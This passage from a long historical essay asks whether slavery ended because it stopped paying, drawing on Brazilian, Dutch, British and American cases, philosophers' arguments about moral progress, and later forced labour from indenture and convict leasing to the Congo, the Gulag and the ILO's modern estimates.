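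Both measures have problems. The immigrant figures come from the 1890 census, two years after abolition, and planters sought immigrants partly because they expected slavery to end. Seyler and Silve deal with this by using where earlier immigrants had settled to predict where later ones would go. The quilombo data cover only settlements that the Brazilian state recognises today, so they may miss places that disappeared. Both results fit the idea that owners defended slavery less when they had other workers, or when keeping slaves became harder.

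Planters also competed with each other, so some could gain from abolition even if it raised their own costs. Seyler and Silve illustrate this with a textbook market that has two sellers, where the first seller's profit is:

profit = (a − 2c₁ + c₂)² / 9

Here a is the highest price any buyer would pay, and c₁ and c₂ are the two planters' costs per bag of coffee. With a at 100 and both costs at 20, the first planter earns 711. Suppose abolition raises his cost only to 25, because he can hire immigrants, but raises his rival's to 35. His profit rises to 803, because the rival grows less and the price of coffee goes up. Brazil had many planters, so none could expect a gain this large, but a region with plenty of immigrants could still benefit at the expense of one without.

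Only nine deputies opposed abolition in Brazil's final vote in May 1888, and eight came from the province of Rio de Janeiro. Few immigrants had gone there, and many of its planters were close to bankruptcy, with little wealth apart from their slaves. They were among the least successful coffee growers, yet they tried to keep slavery the longest. If economic weakness made owners give up slavery, these planters should have been among the first to do so.

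### The late Dutch abolition

The Netherlands is a test case for the idea that capitalism by itself turned people against slavery. The Dutch pioneered modern finance and trade from the early seventeenth century, but they banned the slave trade only in 1814, under British pressure, and slavery only in 1863, thirty years after Britain passed its abolition act.

Seymour Drescher pointed out in 1994 that the Netherlands, a pioneer of capitalism, never produced a major antislavery movement (Smith 2024, *The Currency of Freedom*). He compared this absence to the dog that didn't bark in a Sherlock Holmes story, according to *'Shrewd Sirens of Humanity'*, an article on Dutch defenders of slavery. The essays Gert Oostindie edited in response, *Fifty years later* (1995), largely supported Drescher's argument.

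Trade and finance helped Dutch slavery grow. According to an article in Historical Materialism, plantation slavery in the Dutch Atlantic expanded most in the eighteenth century, when commerce and credit there were growing very fast.

A defender of Eric Williams can fairly reply that he linked abolition to industrial capitalism, and that the Netherlands industrialised late. The Dutch case is therefore stronger evidence against commerce as a cause of abolitionism than against industrialisation. But this defence narrows Williams's claim a good deal, because it concedes that a country could be rich, commercial and skilled at calculating profits for two centuries without its people turning against slavery in large numbers.

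Dutch slave owners were better organised than their opponents. Smith describes research by Lauren Lauret on sixteen of the owners' petitions, in which they steadily added conditions for accepting emancipation. They followed the British example closely and received up to 300 guilders for each person freed in Suriname, plus a continued claim on labour. Without a mass movement against them, the owners had a large say in the timing and terms of emancipation.

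### Did moral arguments change slaveholders' minds?

Mass campaigns relied on moral arguments, which may have had little effect on slaveholders. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues this in *Moral bias and corrective practices* (2015), drawing on the history of American abolitionism. White abolitionists appealed to the Golden Rule and to the equality of all people before God. Slaveholders accepted both principles but denied that either ruled out slavery. Asking them to imagine themselves as slaves didn't work either, because they thought Black people were suited to slavery and they themselves were not.

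Philosophers often recommend adjusting general principles and particular judgements until they fit together, a method called reflective equilibrium. Anderson argues that this didn't clearly favour the abolitionists, since many white Americans on both sides began with racist beliefs, respect for authority and a Bible that seemed to permit slavery, and a slaveholder could make his beliefs consistent without giving up slavery. Anderson thinks people with power over others are biased in their own favour, and that resistance corrects this bias better than argument does. When enslaved people escaped, fought or spoke in public, they gave evidence against the claim that they were content or incapable of freedom.

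John Newton, the English clergyman who wrote "Amazing Grace", is one of Anderson's examples. He was deeply religious while he worked in the slave trade and had no scruples about it. According to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, which describes one of her lectures, he looked back on it with horror only after abolitionists had begun to challenge the trade seriously.

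One could object that Anderson's 2015 paper draws a general lesson from one country. In Britain, hundreds of thousands of people signed petitions in 1792 although no slave rebellion had threatened them. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, also discusses Haiti and Jamaica, and argues that freed people's struggles over their working conditions shaped what others understood by freedom.

The British petitions fit her argument better if it applies mainly to slaveholders. Most signers owned no slaves and would lose little from abolition, so they had less reason to resist the moral case. American abolitionists also collected hundreds of thousands of signatures in the 1830s, but southern members and their northern allies got the House of Representatives to set the petitions aside without discussion for eight years.

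The Quakers are harder for her to explain. Many Quakers in Pennsylvania owned slaves in the early eighteenth century. Members such as John Woolman spent years visiting them at home to persuade them that slavery was wrong, and in 1776 the Philadelphia Quakers' governing meeting barred members from owning slaves. Persuasion therefore changed some slaveholders' minds, though Quakers who refused to free their slaves also faced expulsion from their community.

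Anderson's argument would imply poor prospects for victims who cannot organise a mass protest, such as farmed animals, small children and people not yet born. But people who are not themselves victims can also help correct a moral error. Many countries have laws against child labour and cruelty to animals, and such people campaigned for many of those laws.

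## Was abolition bound to happen?

Slavery was still profitable for most owners when revolts, campaigns and armies ended it. If those efforts had failed, something else might have ended it later. The contingency of abolition, meaning how easily the outcome could have been different, depends on the length of time considered. If we could rerun history from 1750 many times with small changes, such as a different prime minister or a shorter war, the question over decades would be whether Britain freed its slaves in 1833 or in 1870. Over centuries, it would be whether slavery was still legal in much of the world in 1950, and over longer periods, whether slavery ever ended.

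An event can be unlikely within a century but likely within a thousand years. Suppose a mass movement against slavery has a 2 percent chance of beginning in any decade. The chance that one begins is then 18 percent within a century and 87 percent within a thousand years, but a movement that begins centuries later does not help the people enslaved before it. The calculation assumes that the chance never falls, though it might if rulers got better at preventing dissent.

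The answer affects what to expect for other wrongs. If slavery would have ended within a few decades whatever anyone did, opponents of factory farming can reasonably hope that it will eventually end too, but if abolition depended on a rare accident, they can't count on another one.

### How unlikely was the movement?

The historian Christopher Brown argued in *Moral Capital* (2006) that the origins of British abolitionism were "deeply contingent". In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he acknowledged that nobody can prove this either way. He still thinks that abolition was very unlikely from the standpoint of the mid-eighteenth century, mainly because a movement was unlikely to form at all.

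Lack of moral insight wasn't the obstacle to abolition. Roman and early medieval lawyers already held that slavery was against nature, yet for more than a thousand years nobody organised to abolish it. Brown thinks people usually live with what they know to be wrong. He walks past homeless people on his way to work in New York, thinks it is awful, and then remembers he is late. He also eats a lot of meat, though he finds his reasons indefensible. He says "we know exactly what we're doing" to animals, and that later generations will be mistaken if they suppose people today didn't understand.

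He argues that several unusual things had to happen in turn. The Quakers had no priesthood that could silence dissenters, so members who objected to slavery could keep raising it. Many lived in northern colonies where slaves were usually 5 to 10 percent of the population, so they saw slavery but could imagine life without it. Barbados also had many Quakers, but its economy depended on sugar and slavery, and the few who objected had no success.

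The Quakers then had to take the matter to outsiders. When American Quakers asked wealthy members in London to lobby Parliament, the Londoners at first refused because they wanted to avoid controversy. Anthony Benezet, a Philadelphia Quaker, did more than anyone to spread the argument beyond the Quakers, by sending pamphlets all over the colonies and England.

The quarrel between Britain and its American colonies gave Benezet an opening to argue against slavery. When colonists appealed to their rights as Britons, they were told that those rights came with a duty to obey Parliament, so they appealed to natural rights instead. Benezet asked about the natural rights of slaves. British writers called the colonists hypocrites for demanding liberty while owning people, and the colonists replied that British ships had brought the slaves. Hardly anyone in this exchange wanted to free the slaves,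 but both sides were now blaming someone for slavery, which people had long taken for granted. If owning slaves reflected badly on a person, people could show good character by opposing slavery.

Brown thinks the American Revolution made an antislavery movement possible but did not cause one. Someone still had to conceive of a national campaign, and he credits Thomas Clarkson with that. Brown accepts that after 1787 some law against the slave trade or slavery was far more likely. Britain had an antislavery lobby for the next fifty years, and it could lose repeatedly and wait for a friendlier government, as it did until 1806 and again until 1832.

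Brown's account shows that the route to abolition was strange, but not that it was the only one. Abolition could have been likely even if each particular route to it was unlikely. Brown himself mentions that, without the Quakers, Methodist preachers might have started something similar, because they were angry with planters who wouldn't let slaves hear the gospel or learn to read the Bible.

### What MacAskill takes from it

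William MacAskill, a philosopher and a co-founder of effective altruism, relied heavily on Brown in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He argues that thinkers, politicians, former slaves and rebels brought about abolition at a "moment of plasticity", when values could have developed in several different ways. He thinks the present is another such moment, and that today's choices could determine the values of people who live long after us.

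According to Wyman-McCarthy (2023), in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*, Brown emphasises the unusual circumstances after the American Revolution, while MacAskill emphasises the choices of activists. The difference matters for anyone who wants to repeat the success of abolition, because activists can choose to be as stubborn as the Quaker Benjamin Lay, but they can't bring about circumstances like Britain's loss of its American colonies.

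Brown and MacAskill also have different timescales in mind. Brown told 80,000 Hours that without abolition, slavery could have lasted into the early twentieth century. That delay of a few generations would have been terrible for millions of people, but MacAskill is concerned with values that might last for thousands of years, and the British case is much weaker evidence about those.

### Cohen's argument from conflict

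The philosopher Joshua Cohen gives a reason to think slavery was always vulnerable. The argument of Cohen (1997), in *The Arc of the Moral Universe*, has four main premises:

1. Slavery conflicts with slaves' basic interests in material well-being, autonomy and dignity.
2. Slavery is unjust because of that conflict, since slaves would never agree to it if they were free to refuse.
3. The same conflict makes slavery less able to last, because slaves resist and owners have to keep controlling them.
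4. The injustice itself also helps to explain why slavery ended, because people who recognised it opposed slavery for that reason.

Few people now would dispute the first two. The third has good evidence from Saint-Domingue, where slaves won a war, and from the United States and Brazil, where they left in large numbers once they had somewhere to go. But slavery could be "less able to last" and still last a very long time. In the invented example above, a 2 percent chance per decade means an average wait of 500 years for a movement. If slaves' resistance doubled that chance, injustice would be a real cause of abolition, but the average wait would still be 250 years, or about ten generations.

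Owners also learn from resistance. Buchanan's *The Perpetual Struggle* describes a long contest in which people at the top answer each form of resistance with a new strategy, and both sides use moral arguments as weapons. American slaveholders maimed runaways, and because they enslaved people by race, a Black person who escaped was easy to identify and always at risk of capture.

The fourth premise has a problem with timing. Slavery was also unjust in ancient Rome, so its injustice alone can't explain a change in the 1780s. *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (Pomona College, 2021) quotes the philosopher Nicholas Sturgeon, who asked why widespread moral opposition first arose in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and mainly in Britain, France and North America. One answer he discussed is that slavery in the British and French colonies was worse than earlier kinds. If so, more injustice produced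 more opposition, as Cohen would expect. But planters in Barbados had been working slaves to death for over a century before Clarkson began campaigning, so cruelty alone can't explain why opposition arose when it did.

Blake (2012), reviewing Cohen's *The Arc of the Moral Universe and Other Essays*, doubts that knowing an institution is unjust helps much in predicting whether it will survive, because people are good at persuading themselves that what benefits them is just. He adds that much of what made slavery repugnant came back in the South under racial segregation. *Moral Explanations* separates two claims that are easy to confuse: that the injustice of slavery contributed to its end, and that societies in general tend towards justice. Cohen makes a good case for the first claim, but only the second would give much reason to expect other wrongs to end.

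### Industrialisation

Mass opposition to slavery appeared in the same country as the Industrial Revolution and at about the same time, which suggests that the two were connected. Manchester, a fast-growing cotton town, supplied about a sixth of the signatures on the petitions of 1788. Brown thinks there is still more to say about this connection.

He is much more dismissive of the idea that growing wealth makes people kinder. The richest countries of eighteenth-century Europe were deeply committed to slavery, and so was Rome. He prefers a version based on class, in which economic growth and wider voting rights gave power to people who were rich enough to take part in politics but not to own slaves, and who resented those who did. This fits what happened in Britain after 1832, though Brown points out that the United States was a republic with many voters and still had widespread slavery.

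He also does not think machines would have ended slavery. Field labour was only one use for slaves, and a machine that picks cotton would not replace most of the others. Roman slaves worked as clerks and administrators, rulers raised captive boys as soldiers, and owners everywhere used slaves for sex and for display. Brown says the typical slave in history was a girl or a child, not a strong man.

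### Sauer's mechanisms of moral improvement

Hanno Sauer, in *Moral Teleology* (2023), defends the unfashionable view that history leans towards moral improvement. He doesn't claim that progress is guaranteed or that it has a final goal. His argument is about how societies copy rules:

1. Each generation learns its norms from the last, and copies them imperfectly.
2. Some of the changes are random, but others aren't, because people prefer to keep rules that serve their interests.
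3. People also move to societies that treat them better, and other societies imitate the successful ones.
4. Rules that let more people cooperate on fairer terms therefore tend to spread.

His best example is the law code of Magdeburg, a medieval German city. Among other reforms, the code stopped holding fathers responsible for murders their sons committed, and over 80 cities copied it.

But slave law also spread by imitation. Barbados passed a comprehensive slave code in 1661, and Jamaica and then South Carolina copied it because Barbados was getting rich. Imitation spreads whatever works for the people who choose what to copy. Migration has the same limitation. Free settlers did tend to choose Ohio over Kentucky, as Sauer would predict, but the slaves in Kentucky weren't free to move there.

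Sauer also argues that social movements improve society on balance, because those that fail leave it much as it was and those that succeed change it. Nat Turner's rebellion is a counterexample, since it failed and Virginia responded with harsher laws. Movements to make things worse can also succeed, as Napoleon's did when he restored slavery in Guadeloupe.

One objection is that almost nothing improved morally for thousands of years. Sauer answers that economic growth and science also advanced very little for most of history and then sped up, so moral progress may come in bursts too. That is possible, but we can't use a theory that fits both long stagnation and sudden progress to predict when the next burst will come or whether it will help chickens.

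### Did slavery end independently in different places?

Classical Athens and the campaign of 1787 are about 23 centuries apart, and Brown knows of no movement in that time that aimed to abolish slavery everywhere. If there had been a 2 percent chance of one starting in each decade, the chance of none starting in all that time would have been about 1 percent. So the true chance per decade was probably lower under the conditions of those centuries. Someone who thinks abolition was inevitable can reply that cheap printing, newspapers and elected parliaments had changed those conditions by 1787.

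Rulers and reformers did sometimes try to restrict slavery. The Chinese emperor Wang Mang banned the sale of slaves in AD 9 but repealed the ban three years later. Spain outlawed the enslavement of Native Americans in 1542, but its colonists bought more Africans. In West Africa, Muslim reformers tried to stop the sale of Muslims to Christian traders. These measures protected only some people or lasted only a short time, and none abolished slavery in general.

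Abolition happened quickly after 1787. Brazil, the last country in the Americas to abolish slavery, did so in 1888. Saudi Arabia followed in 1962 and Mauritania in 1981, and slavery is now legal nowhere. Either a common cause led many countries to abolish it, or the idea spread from a few. If countries with little contact had abolished slavery independently, that would be evidence for a common cause.

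| Case | What brought it about | Connection to the British movement |
|---|---|---|
| Northern US states, from 1777 | Quakers and the Revolution | Same origins |
| Saint-Domingue, 1791–1804 | Slave revolt and war | Little or none |
| Korea, 1801 (state slaves only) | Government decree, after many had fled | None |
| Tunisia, 1846 | Ruler's decree | Britain's consul encouraged it |
| Brazil, 1850 (slave trade) | Naval blockade | British force |
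| Russia, 1861 (serfs) | Defeat in the Crimean War | Indirect: Britain was among the victors |
| Netherlands, 1863 | Negotiation with owners | British example |
| Zanzibar, 1873 (slave trade) | Threat of blockade | British force |

Most of these cases trace back to Britain or to the Quakers and revolutionaries who started the British movement, so they are closer to one event than to eight independent ones. The movement's success in Britain mattered a great deal because Britain had the strongest navy. Denmark passed a law against its own slave trade in 1792, fifteen years before Britain, but it couldn't stop other countries' ships.

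The exceptions count somewhat against Brown. Korea's government freed about 66,000 of its own slaves and burned the registers, independently of Clarkson's campaign. So many slaves had run away that the system was already failing, as Cohen's third premise predicts. Private owners, however, kept their slaves until 1894. Haiti even spread emancipation abroad. In 1816 its president, Alexandre Pétion, armed Simón Bolívar in return for a promise to free the slaves of Spanish America.

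Without the British movement, slavery would probably still have ended in some places where slaves could fight or flee, but it would probably have stayed legal in much of the world for at least several more decades. It is much harder to say whether it would have lasted to the present, because there are too few independent cases. Brown argues that owners would have found new uses for slaves, which is plausible but untested.

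### Do moral views converge?

People now agree almost everywhere that slavery is wrong. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) reject two arguments that could use this as evidence that humanity gradually works out what is right, one from how much people already agree on and the other from past moral progress. They ask whether most people will come to hold the correct moral view and be moved to act on it, whatever it turns out to be, which is a demanding standard. Someone with that motive would change course on learning that a different act was better.

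Abolition happened without its supporters sharing a motive. French commissioners freed slaves because they needed soldiers, British ministers wanted the votes of Dissenters, and planters in São Paulo had found immigrants to replace their workers. There is no reason to expect their interests to line up again on the next question. A summary of Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* adds that present agreement depends on the limits of existing technology. People haven't yet had to disagree about options that aren't available yet.

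Abolition may also have helped create the moral consensus that now makes it seem inevitable. Brown thinks the campaign against slavery helped turn the British public against flogging sailors, and that the movement for women's rights grew directly out of that campaign.

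## Coercion after abolition, and atrocities that did not pay

Abolition ended the legal ownership of people, but forced labor was still useful to employers. If profit sustains coercion, new forms of coercion should have appeared wherever employers could gain from them and governments allowed them. They often did, including in countries that had just abolished slavery.

### Apprentices and indentured workers

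In August 1834, slaves aged six and over in most of Britain's Caribbean colonies became "apprentices". They had to work for their former owners without pay for up to 45 hours a week, until 1840 for field workers and 1838 for others. Owners could no longer flog them, but a magistrate could order a flogging or send them to the treadmill in the local workhouse.

Owners received this unpaid work as part of their compensation for giving up slavery. At 8 percent interest, six years of a person's work is worth about 41 percent as much as thirty years of it, though the shorter working week made the six years worth less.

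Apprenticeship ended in August 1838, two years early for field workers. The abolitionist Joseph Sturge had investigated it in the Caribbean and helped publish the story of James Williams, a young Jamaican apprentice who described repeated floggings. Another petition campaign followed. Colonial assemblies gave in partly because they expected Parliament to act if they didn't, and partly because they feared unrest if house servants went free that summer and field workers did not. Planters still wanted the last two years of field workers' apprenticeship, which made up more than a quarter of the value of the original six.

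Many planters then turned to India. Between the 1830s and 1917, recruiters sent more than a million Indians to sugar colonies such as Mauritius, British Guiana, Trinidad and Fiji, usually on five-year contracts. Magistrates could jail workers for missing work, and police could arrest them for leaving the estate without a pass. In British Guiana and Trinidad, taxpayers paid about a third of the cost of bringing the workers over, so former slaves helped pay for people who competed with them for jobs.

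Historians disagree about how coercive indenture was. Hugh Tinker called his 1974 history of it *A New System of Slavery*, while David Northrup and others stress that most migrants signed willingly to escape poverty. Both can be right, because a person can take a job willingly and then be imprisoned for trying to leave it.

Sugar planters still wanted Indian workers when indenture ended. Indian nationalists had campaigned against indenture for years, and reports of the abuse of Indian women in Fiji made ending it a national cause. The government of India stopped recruitment in 1917, when it also needed men for the war, and Fiji cancelled its last contracts in 1920.

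### Prison for leaving a job in Britain

Employers in Britain could also have workers sent to prison. Under the law of master and servant, a worker who left before a contract ended committed a crime and could be sentenced to up to three months' hard labour, while an employer who broke the same contract faced only a civil claim. Between 1858 and 1875, when Britain was an industrial country that had spent decades fighting slavery abroad, the authorities in England and Wales prosecuted about 10,000 workers a year. These workers had chosen their jobs and their contracts expired, so they were far better off than slaves.

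Suresh Naidu and Noam Yuchtman found in *Coercive Contract Enforcement* (2013) that employers in textile, iron and coal districts brought more prosecutions under the law when demand for those products rose. Suppose a miner signs on for a year at 20 shillings a week, and a coal boom raises pay elsewhere to 26. He now wants to leave, and his employer can save 6 shillings a week by threatening him with prison. Economic growth therefore increased the use of force, as Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model predicts when prices rise faster than workers' alternatives.

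The threat of prison may have somewhat benefited workers. If pay elsewhere fell to 16 shillings in a slump, the miner would still get 20, and an employer could afford to promise steady pay only if the miner couldn't leave in a boom. Naidu and Yuchtman found that after Parliament abolished these criminal penalties in 1875, wages rose more in counties with more past prosecutions, but also fluctuated more with demand. The rise in wages therefore overstates what workers gained. Campbell, Brodeur and colleagues reproduced all of the study's regression tables in *Robustness Report on "Coercive Contract Enforcement"*.

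Employers were still using the law heavily in the early 1870s, so it hadn't become useless to them. Trade unions had campaigned against it, and the Reform Act of 1867 had given the vote to many working men in the towns, whose support both main parties wanted.

### Convict leasing

The Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery in the United States "except as a punishment for crime". Southern states used the exception to lease prisoners to railways, mines, plantations and turpentine camps. The states collected fees and saved the cost of running prisons, while companies got workers who couldn't quit or strike. Most of the prisoners were Black men, many convicted of vagrancy or petty theft. A Mississippi law of 1876 made stealing a pig punishable by up to five years in prison.

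Leased convicts could be even worse off than slaves, because nobody lost much money when they died. If harsher treatment raised a slave's risk of death by five percentage points a year, an owner who could have sold him for $1,000 lost $50 a year on average. A company that leased a convict paid only rent and could ask the state for another man. According to the historian David Oshinsky, Alabama officials reported that more than 40 percent of their convicts in mining camps died in 1870.

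Tennessee gave up convict leasing because resistance made it expensive. Coal companies had been using convicts to replace free miners, and in 1891 and 1892 the miners stormed the stockades and released hundreds of prisoners. The state had to pay for a militia to guard the mines, which cost more than the leases brought in, so it let the system lapse in 1896. Florida ended leasing in 1923, after an overseer at a lumber camp whipped Martin Tabert, a young white man from North Dakota, and he died. Alabama was the last state to stop, in 1928.

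The recession of 1907 reduced what companies in Georgia would pay to lease convicts, just as campaigners for better roads wanted the state to use them. So Georgia ended leasing in 1908 and put prisoners to work for the state instead, building roads in chain gangs.

### Rubber in the Congo

King Leopold II of Belgium won other European governments' support for his personal colony, the Congo Free State, partly by promising to end the slave trade there. He ruled it from 1885 to 1908. When the colony proved expensive to run, he declared in 1891 and 1892 that all land and raw materials belonged to the state, and then gave private companies exclusive rights to rubber in large areas (Lowes and Montero 2021, *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule*). The new pneumatic tyre had just increased demand for rubber, which made coerced labour more valuable, as the cotton gin had done earlier.

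Two companies, Abir and Anversoise, forced villagers to collect wild rubber as a tax. Each man had to deliver about four kilograms of dried rubber every two weeks, which in one area took around ten of every fourteen days. Armed guards whipped or killed men who fell short, and held their families hostage. To prove they weren't wasting ammunition, guards had to bring back a human hand for every bullet they used. In 1903 one Abir post received 17,600 rifle cartridges.

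The companies made enormous profits, and the state took 2 percent of those profits. Leopold was also the majority stakeholder in both companies. An estimated ten million people, about half the population, died in the Congo between 1880 and 1920, many of them from hunger and disease. That estimate is very rough because nobody had counted the population beforehand.

The system also destroyed the source of its profits. The rubber came mainly from delicate vines that careless tapping killed. The companies had contracts for 30 and 50 years, so they had reason to protect the vines, but they paid their European agents by how much rubber came in and set quotas by the number of men in each village. By 1905 the vines were nearly exhausted. Campaigners in Europe were also condemning the companies' methods, and both companies left in 1906. We can't tell which pressure would have been enough alone, because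 the two came together. Cheaper rubber from plantations in Asia lowered prices only after 1910.

Belgium took over the colony in 1908 and announced a break with Leopold's methods. *After Red Rubber*, a study of the Aruwimi District between 1908 and 1914, found that companies and soldiers continued to use violence there.

Lowes and Montero measured the lasting damage by comparing places just inside and just outside the old concession borders. Officials had drawn those borders along river basins when Europeans knew little about the interior, so the two sides should have been similar beforehand. In surveys from 2007 and 2014, people inside the borders had less education and wealth and worse health. The companies had killed or replaced chiefs who wouldn't enforce the quotas, and village chiefs inside the borders are still 35 percentage points less likely to be elected. They also provide fewer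 services, such as maintaining roads and schools. These losses continued for a century after the companies left, and none of them reduced Leopold's profits.

### Forced labour today

The International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency, defines forced labour as work that people do against their will under threat of a penalty. It estimated that 27.6 million people were in forced labour on any given day in 2021. Nearly 4 million of them worked for governments, for example in prisons or through the abuse of military conscription. Walk Free's *Global Estimates of Modern Slavery* adds 22 million people in forced marriages, which gives the widely quoted total of 49.6 million in "modern slavery".

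The 27.6 million were about 0.35 percent of the world's population, while slaves made up about 13 percent of the United States population in 1860. The ILO's definition is also much broader than legal ownership, since it includes people trapped by debt or by an employer who has taken their passport.

In 2024 the ILO put the yearly illegal profits from privately imposed forced labour at $236 billion, as CTV News reported. That was 37 percent more than in its estimate of a decade earlier. Dividing the profits by the number of people gives very different results for different kinds of work:

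| Type of forced labour | People | Yearly profit | Profit per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial sexual exploitation | 6.3 million | $173 billion | About $27,000 |
| All other private forced labour | About 17.4 million | About $63 billion | About $3,600 |

These profits help explain why coercion continues although it is illegal almost everywhere. They don't show that forced workers produce more than free ones, because the ILO counts much of the money as wages that employers took from workers. The profit figures also leave out what the victims suffered.

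The numbers are also much less certain than they look. ILO, Walk Free and IOM's *Global Estimates of Modern Slavery* (2025), which explains the methods, says that the 68 national surveys of forced labour covered countries with only 37 percent of the world's population. There was no survey in China, the researchers judged the results from India and Pakistan too weak to use, and interviewers couldn't work in countries at war. The researchers filled the gaps with a statistical model, which they tested by leaving out one surveyed country at a time and predicting its figure from the rest. The typical error was about 99,300 people, almost as large as the average country estimate of 105,400. The global total changed by only about 1 percent in the same test, so no single surveyed country determines it, but the test can't show what a survey in China would have found.

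The estimate for sexual exploitation is weaker still. Household surveys pick up too few cases, so the researchers used records of trafficking victims whom charities and agencies had helped, and these victims may not be typical. Nearly three-quarters of the estimated profits therefore come from the category with the poorest data.

It is even harder to say whether forced labour is growing. The estimate for adults outside the sex trade rose from 13 million in 2016 to 16 million in the latest edition, partly because the methods changed and the surveys covered more countries. The ILO, Walk Free and IOM attribute 2.7 million of the rise to a real increase, but subtracting the figures they use gives 2.2 million. In *How can we estimate modern slavery globally?*, the statisticians Seymour and Silverman think it would be rash to infer any definite trend. They regard the totals as rough orders of magnitude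 and suggest that greater public awareness could have made victims more willing to report what happened to them.

### Cotton in Uzbekistan

In Uzbekistan the government itself organised forced labour. Local officials sent students, teachers and nurses to pick cotton every autumn under Islam Karimov, who was president until he died in 2016. Campaigners estimated that more than a million people had to go. The state bought the crop from farmers at a low fixed price and exported it for much more. Forced labour was illegal, but officials had quotas to fill and could lose their jobs if they missed them. People missed lessons and medical care as a result, but the officials didn't bear that loss.

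More than 300 clothing companies pledged not to use Uzbek cotton. Karimov's government largely stopped sending young children to the fields in about 2012, but continued to send adults and older students. In 2017 his successor, Shavkat Mirziyoyev, ordered students, teachers and health workers back from the harvest. His government raised pickers' pay, and in 2020 it abolished the cotton quotas. ILO monitors estimated that the share of pickers working under coercion fell from about 14 percent in 2015 to 1 percent in 2021. Campaigners ended the boycott in March 2022.

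The boycott and the change of president both contributed, and their effects are hard to separate. The government of neighbouring Turkmenistan also forces public employees to pick cotton. Clothing companies boycotted Turkmen cotton too, and the United States banned it in 2018, but the forced labour continued, so buyers' pressure was not enough by itself. It probably had more influence on Mirziyoyev than on Turkmenistan's government because he wanted foreign investment and planned to export clothes instead of raw cotton, which would require Western brands as customers.

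### The Gulag

The Gulag was the Soviet Union's system of forced-labour camps. Around 18 million people passed through its camps and colonies between 1930 and 1953. Prisoners cut timber, dug mines and built canals and railways, often in the far north, where few free workers would go without high pay.

Stalin's government arrested people and then looked for work for them. When it began deporting peasants and expanding the camps around 1930, the security police suddenly had several hundred thousand people to employ. According to the historian Oleg Khlevnyuk, in *The Scale, Structure and Trends of Development*, the police initially had no coherent plan for using them. In 1937 and 1938 the police also shot about 680,000 people, many of them fit to work, which makes no sense if the aim was to get labour.

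The economist Paul Gregory, who edited a study of the Gulag's economics with Valery Lazarev, describes internal reports in which senior administrators examined the system closely. They knew that many camps needed subsidies and that prisoners usually produced less than free workers. Guards were expensive, and hungry prisoners who gained little from hard work did as little as they could. Some camps did make money, including the Kolyma gold mines while the ore lay near the surface.

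In 1949 and 1951, officials at the ministry that ran the camps drew up plans to turn many prisoners into exiles. As Aleksei Tikhonov explains, the exiles would have lived in remote regions and worked at the ministry's own sites. The officials, who had no moral objection to the camps, wanted to meet their production targets and tighten control over the remaining prisoners.

Large releases did happen under Stalin, but for political reasons. Golfo Alexopoulos, who studied the amnesty of 1945, found that Stalin ordered it at great cost to the camp system and over the objections of the security police who ran the camps. It wasn't designed to ease labour shortages or to get rid of unproductive prisoners.

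Within a month of Stalin's death on 5 March 1953, his successors announced an amnesty that freed about 1.2 million people, nearly half of all prisoners. As Khlevnyuk recounts in *The Economy of the OGPU, NKVD and MVD of the USSR, 1930-1953*, they also scrapped many costly construction projects. One was an Arctic railway, where workers left locomotives on the tundra. Most political prisoners had to wait longer, and strikes and revolts at Norilsk, Vorkuta and Kengir in 1953 and 1954 added to the pressure to release them.

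The Gulag therefore partly supports the efficiency claim. Its poor returns gave Stalin's successors, who already had the figures, a reason to shrink it quickly. But those returns had not led Stalin to do so.

The Gulag may still have benefited the state economically, even though many camps lost money, because fear of arrest could have made workers outside the camps accept lower pay and harsher discipline. From 1940, they could go to prison for leaving a job without permission. The effect of this threat is hard to test, but it can't have been essential to growth, because the Soviet economy grew quickly in the 1950s after the camps had shrunk, and in 1956 the government stopped prosecuting people for quitting.

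### The Holocaust

Nazi Germany and its collaborators murdered about six million Jews during the Second World War. Germany was so short of workers that by 1944 it was relying on the labor of more than seven million foreign civilians and prisoners of war, most of whom it had brought in by force. It still killed large numbers of Jews who could work, including many already working for the German army.

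German officials raised economic concerns at the time. An official in the occupied Baltic region asked whether to spare Jews whom the army needed, and in December 1941 the ministry in Berlin replied that economic considerations should play no part in the matter. In September 1942 General Curt von Gienanth, who commanded the army in occupied Poland, warned that removing skilled Jewish workers would damage war production, and he lost his post within weeks.

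In November 1943 the SS, which ran the camps, shot about 42,000 Jews in two days at Majdanek, Trawniki and Poniatowa. Many of them worked in SS businesses. SS leaders feared more revolts after prisoners at Treblinka and Sobibor had risen up. In the spring and summer of 1944, when Germany was losing the war, German and Hungarian officials deported about 440,000 Jews from Hungary in under two months. Most went to Auschwitz, where the SS murdered about three-quarters of them on arrival.

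The deportations used less transport than people sometimes suppose. Roughly 2,000 trains carried Jews to their deaths over about three years, on a railway that ran more than 20,000 trains a day. The army could also get priority, as it did in the winter of 1942–43, when the railway stopped most deportations for a month. The loss of workers did much more economic harm.

Some historians give economic motives a larger role in the killing. Götz Aly argues that stolen Jewish property helped pay for the war and kept ordinary Germans loyal. Adam Tooze and Christian Gerlach link the speed of the murders in Poland in 1942 to a food shortage, since Nazi leaders wanted to feed fewer people. These motives can help explain the timing and why so many people took part. But the government could steal property without killing its owners, and had been doing so since the 1930s. The food shortage also doesn't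 explain why the government singled out Jews, or why it killed workers whose output it needed.

Nazi Germany's treatment of Soviet prisoners of war shows that economic pressure could influence its leadership. About two million of the more than three million Soviet soldiers captured in 1941 had died by early 1942, mostly from hunger, cold and disease. As the labour shortage worsened, German officials began sending more of the survivors to mines and factories and feeding them somewhat better, though huge numbers still died. The Germans also delayed murdering some Jews because their labour was useful. The Łódź ghetto, whose workshops supplied the army, lasted until August 1944, when the Germans deported almost everyone left in it, mostly to Auschwitz.

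### Rulers who don't pay

The four-cell table, which sorts practices by whether they were efficient and whether they ended, gives this result when "efficient" means that a practice paid the people in charge:

| | Ended | Persisted |
|---|---|---|
| **Inefficient** | The Gulag's mass camps after Stalin's death; the Congo concessions once the vines were nearly gone; convict leasing in Tennessee | The Gulag under Stalin; the Holocaust, until Germany's defeat |
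| **Efficient** | Apprenticeship; Indian indenture; prison for breach of contract in Britain | Private forced labour today |

Convict leasing elsewhere is a less clear case, since states often ended the leases but kept the forced work. Uzbek cotton is also hard to classify, because the boycott was making forced labour less profitable by the time the government ended it.

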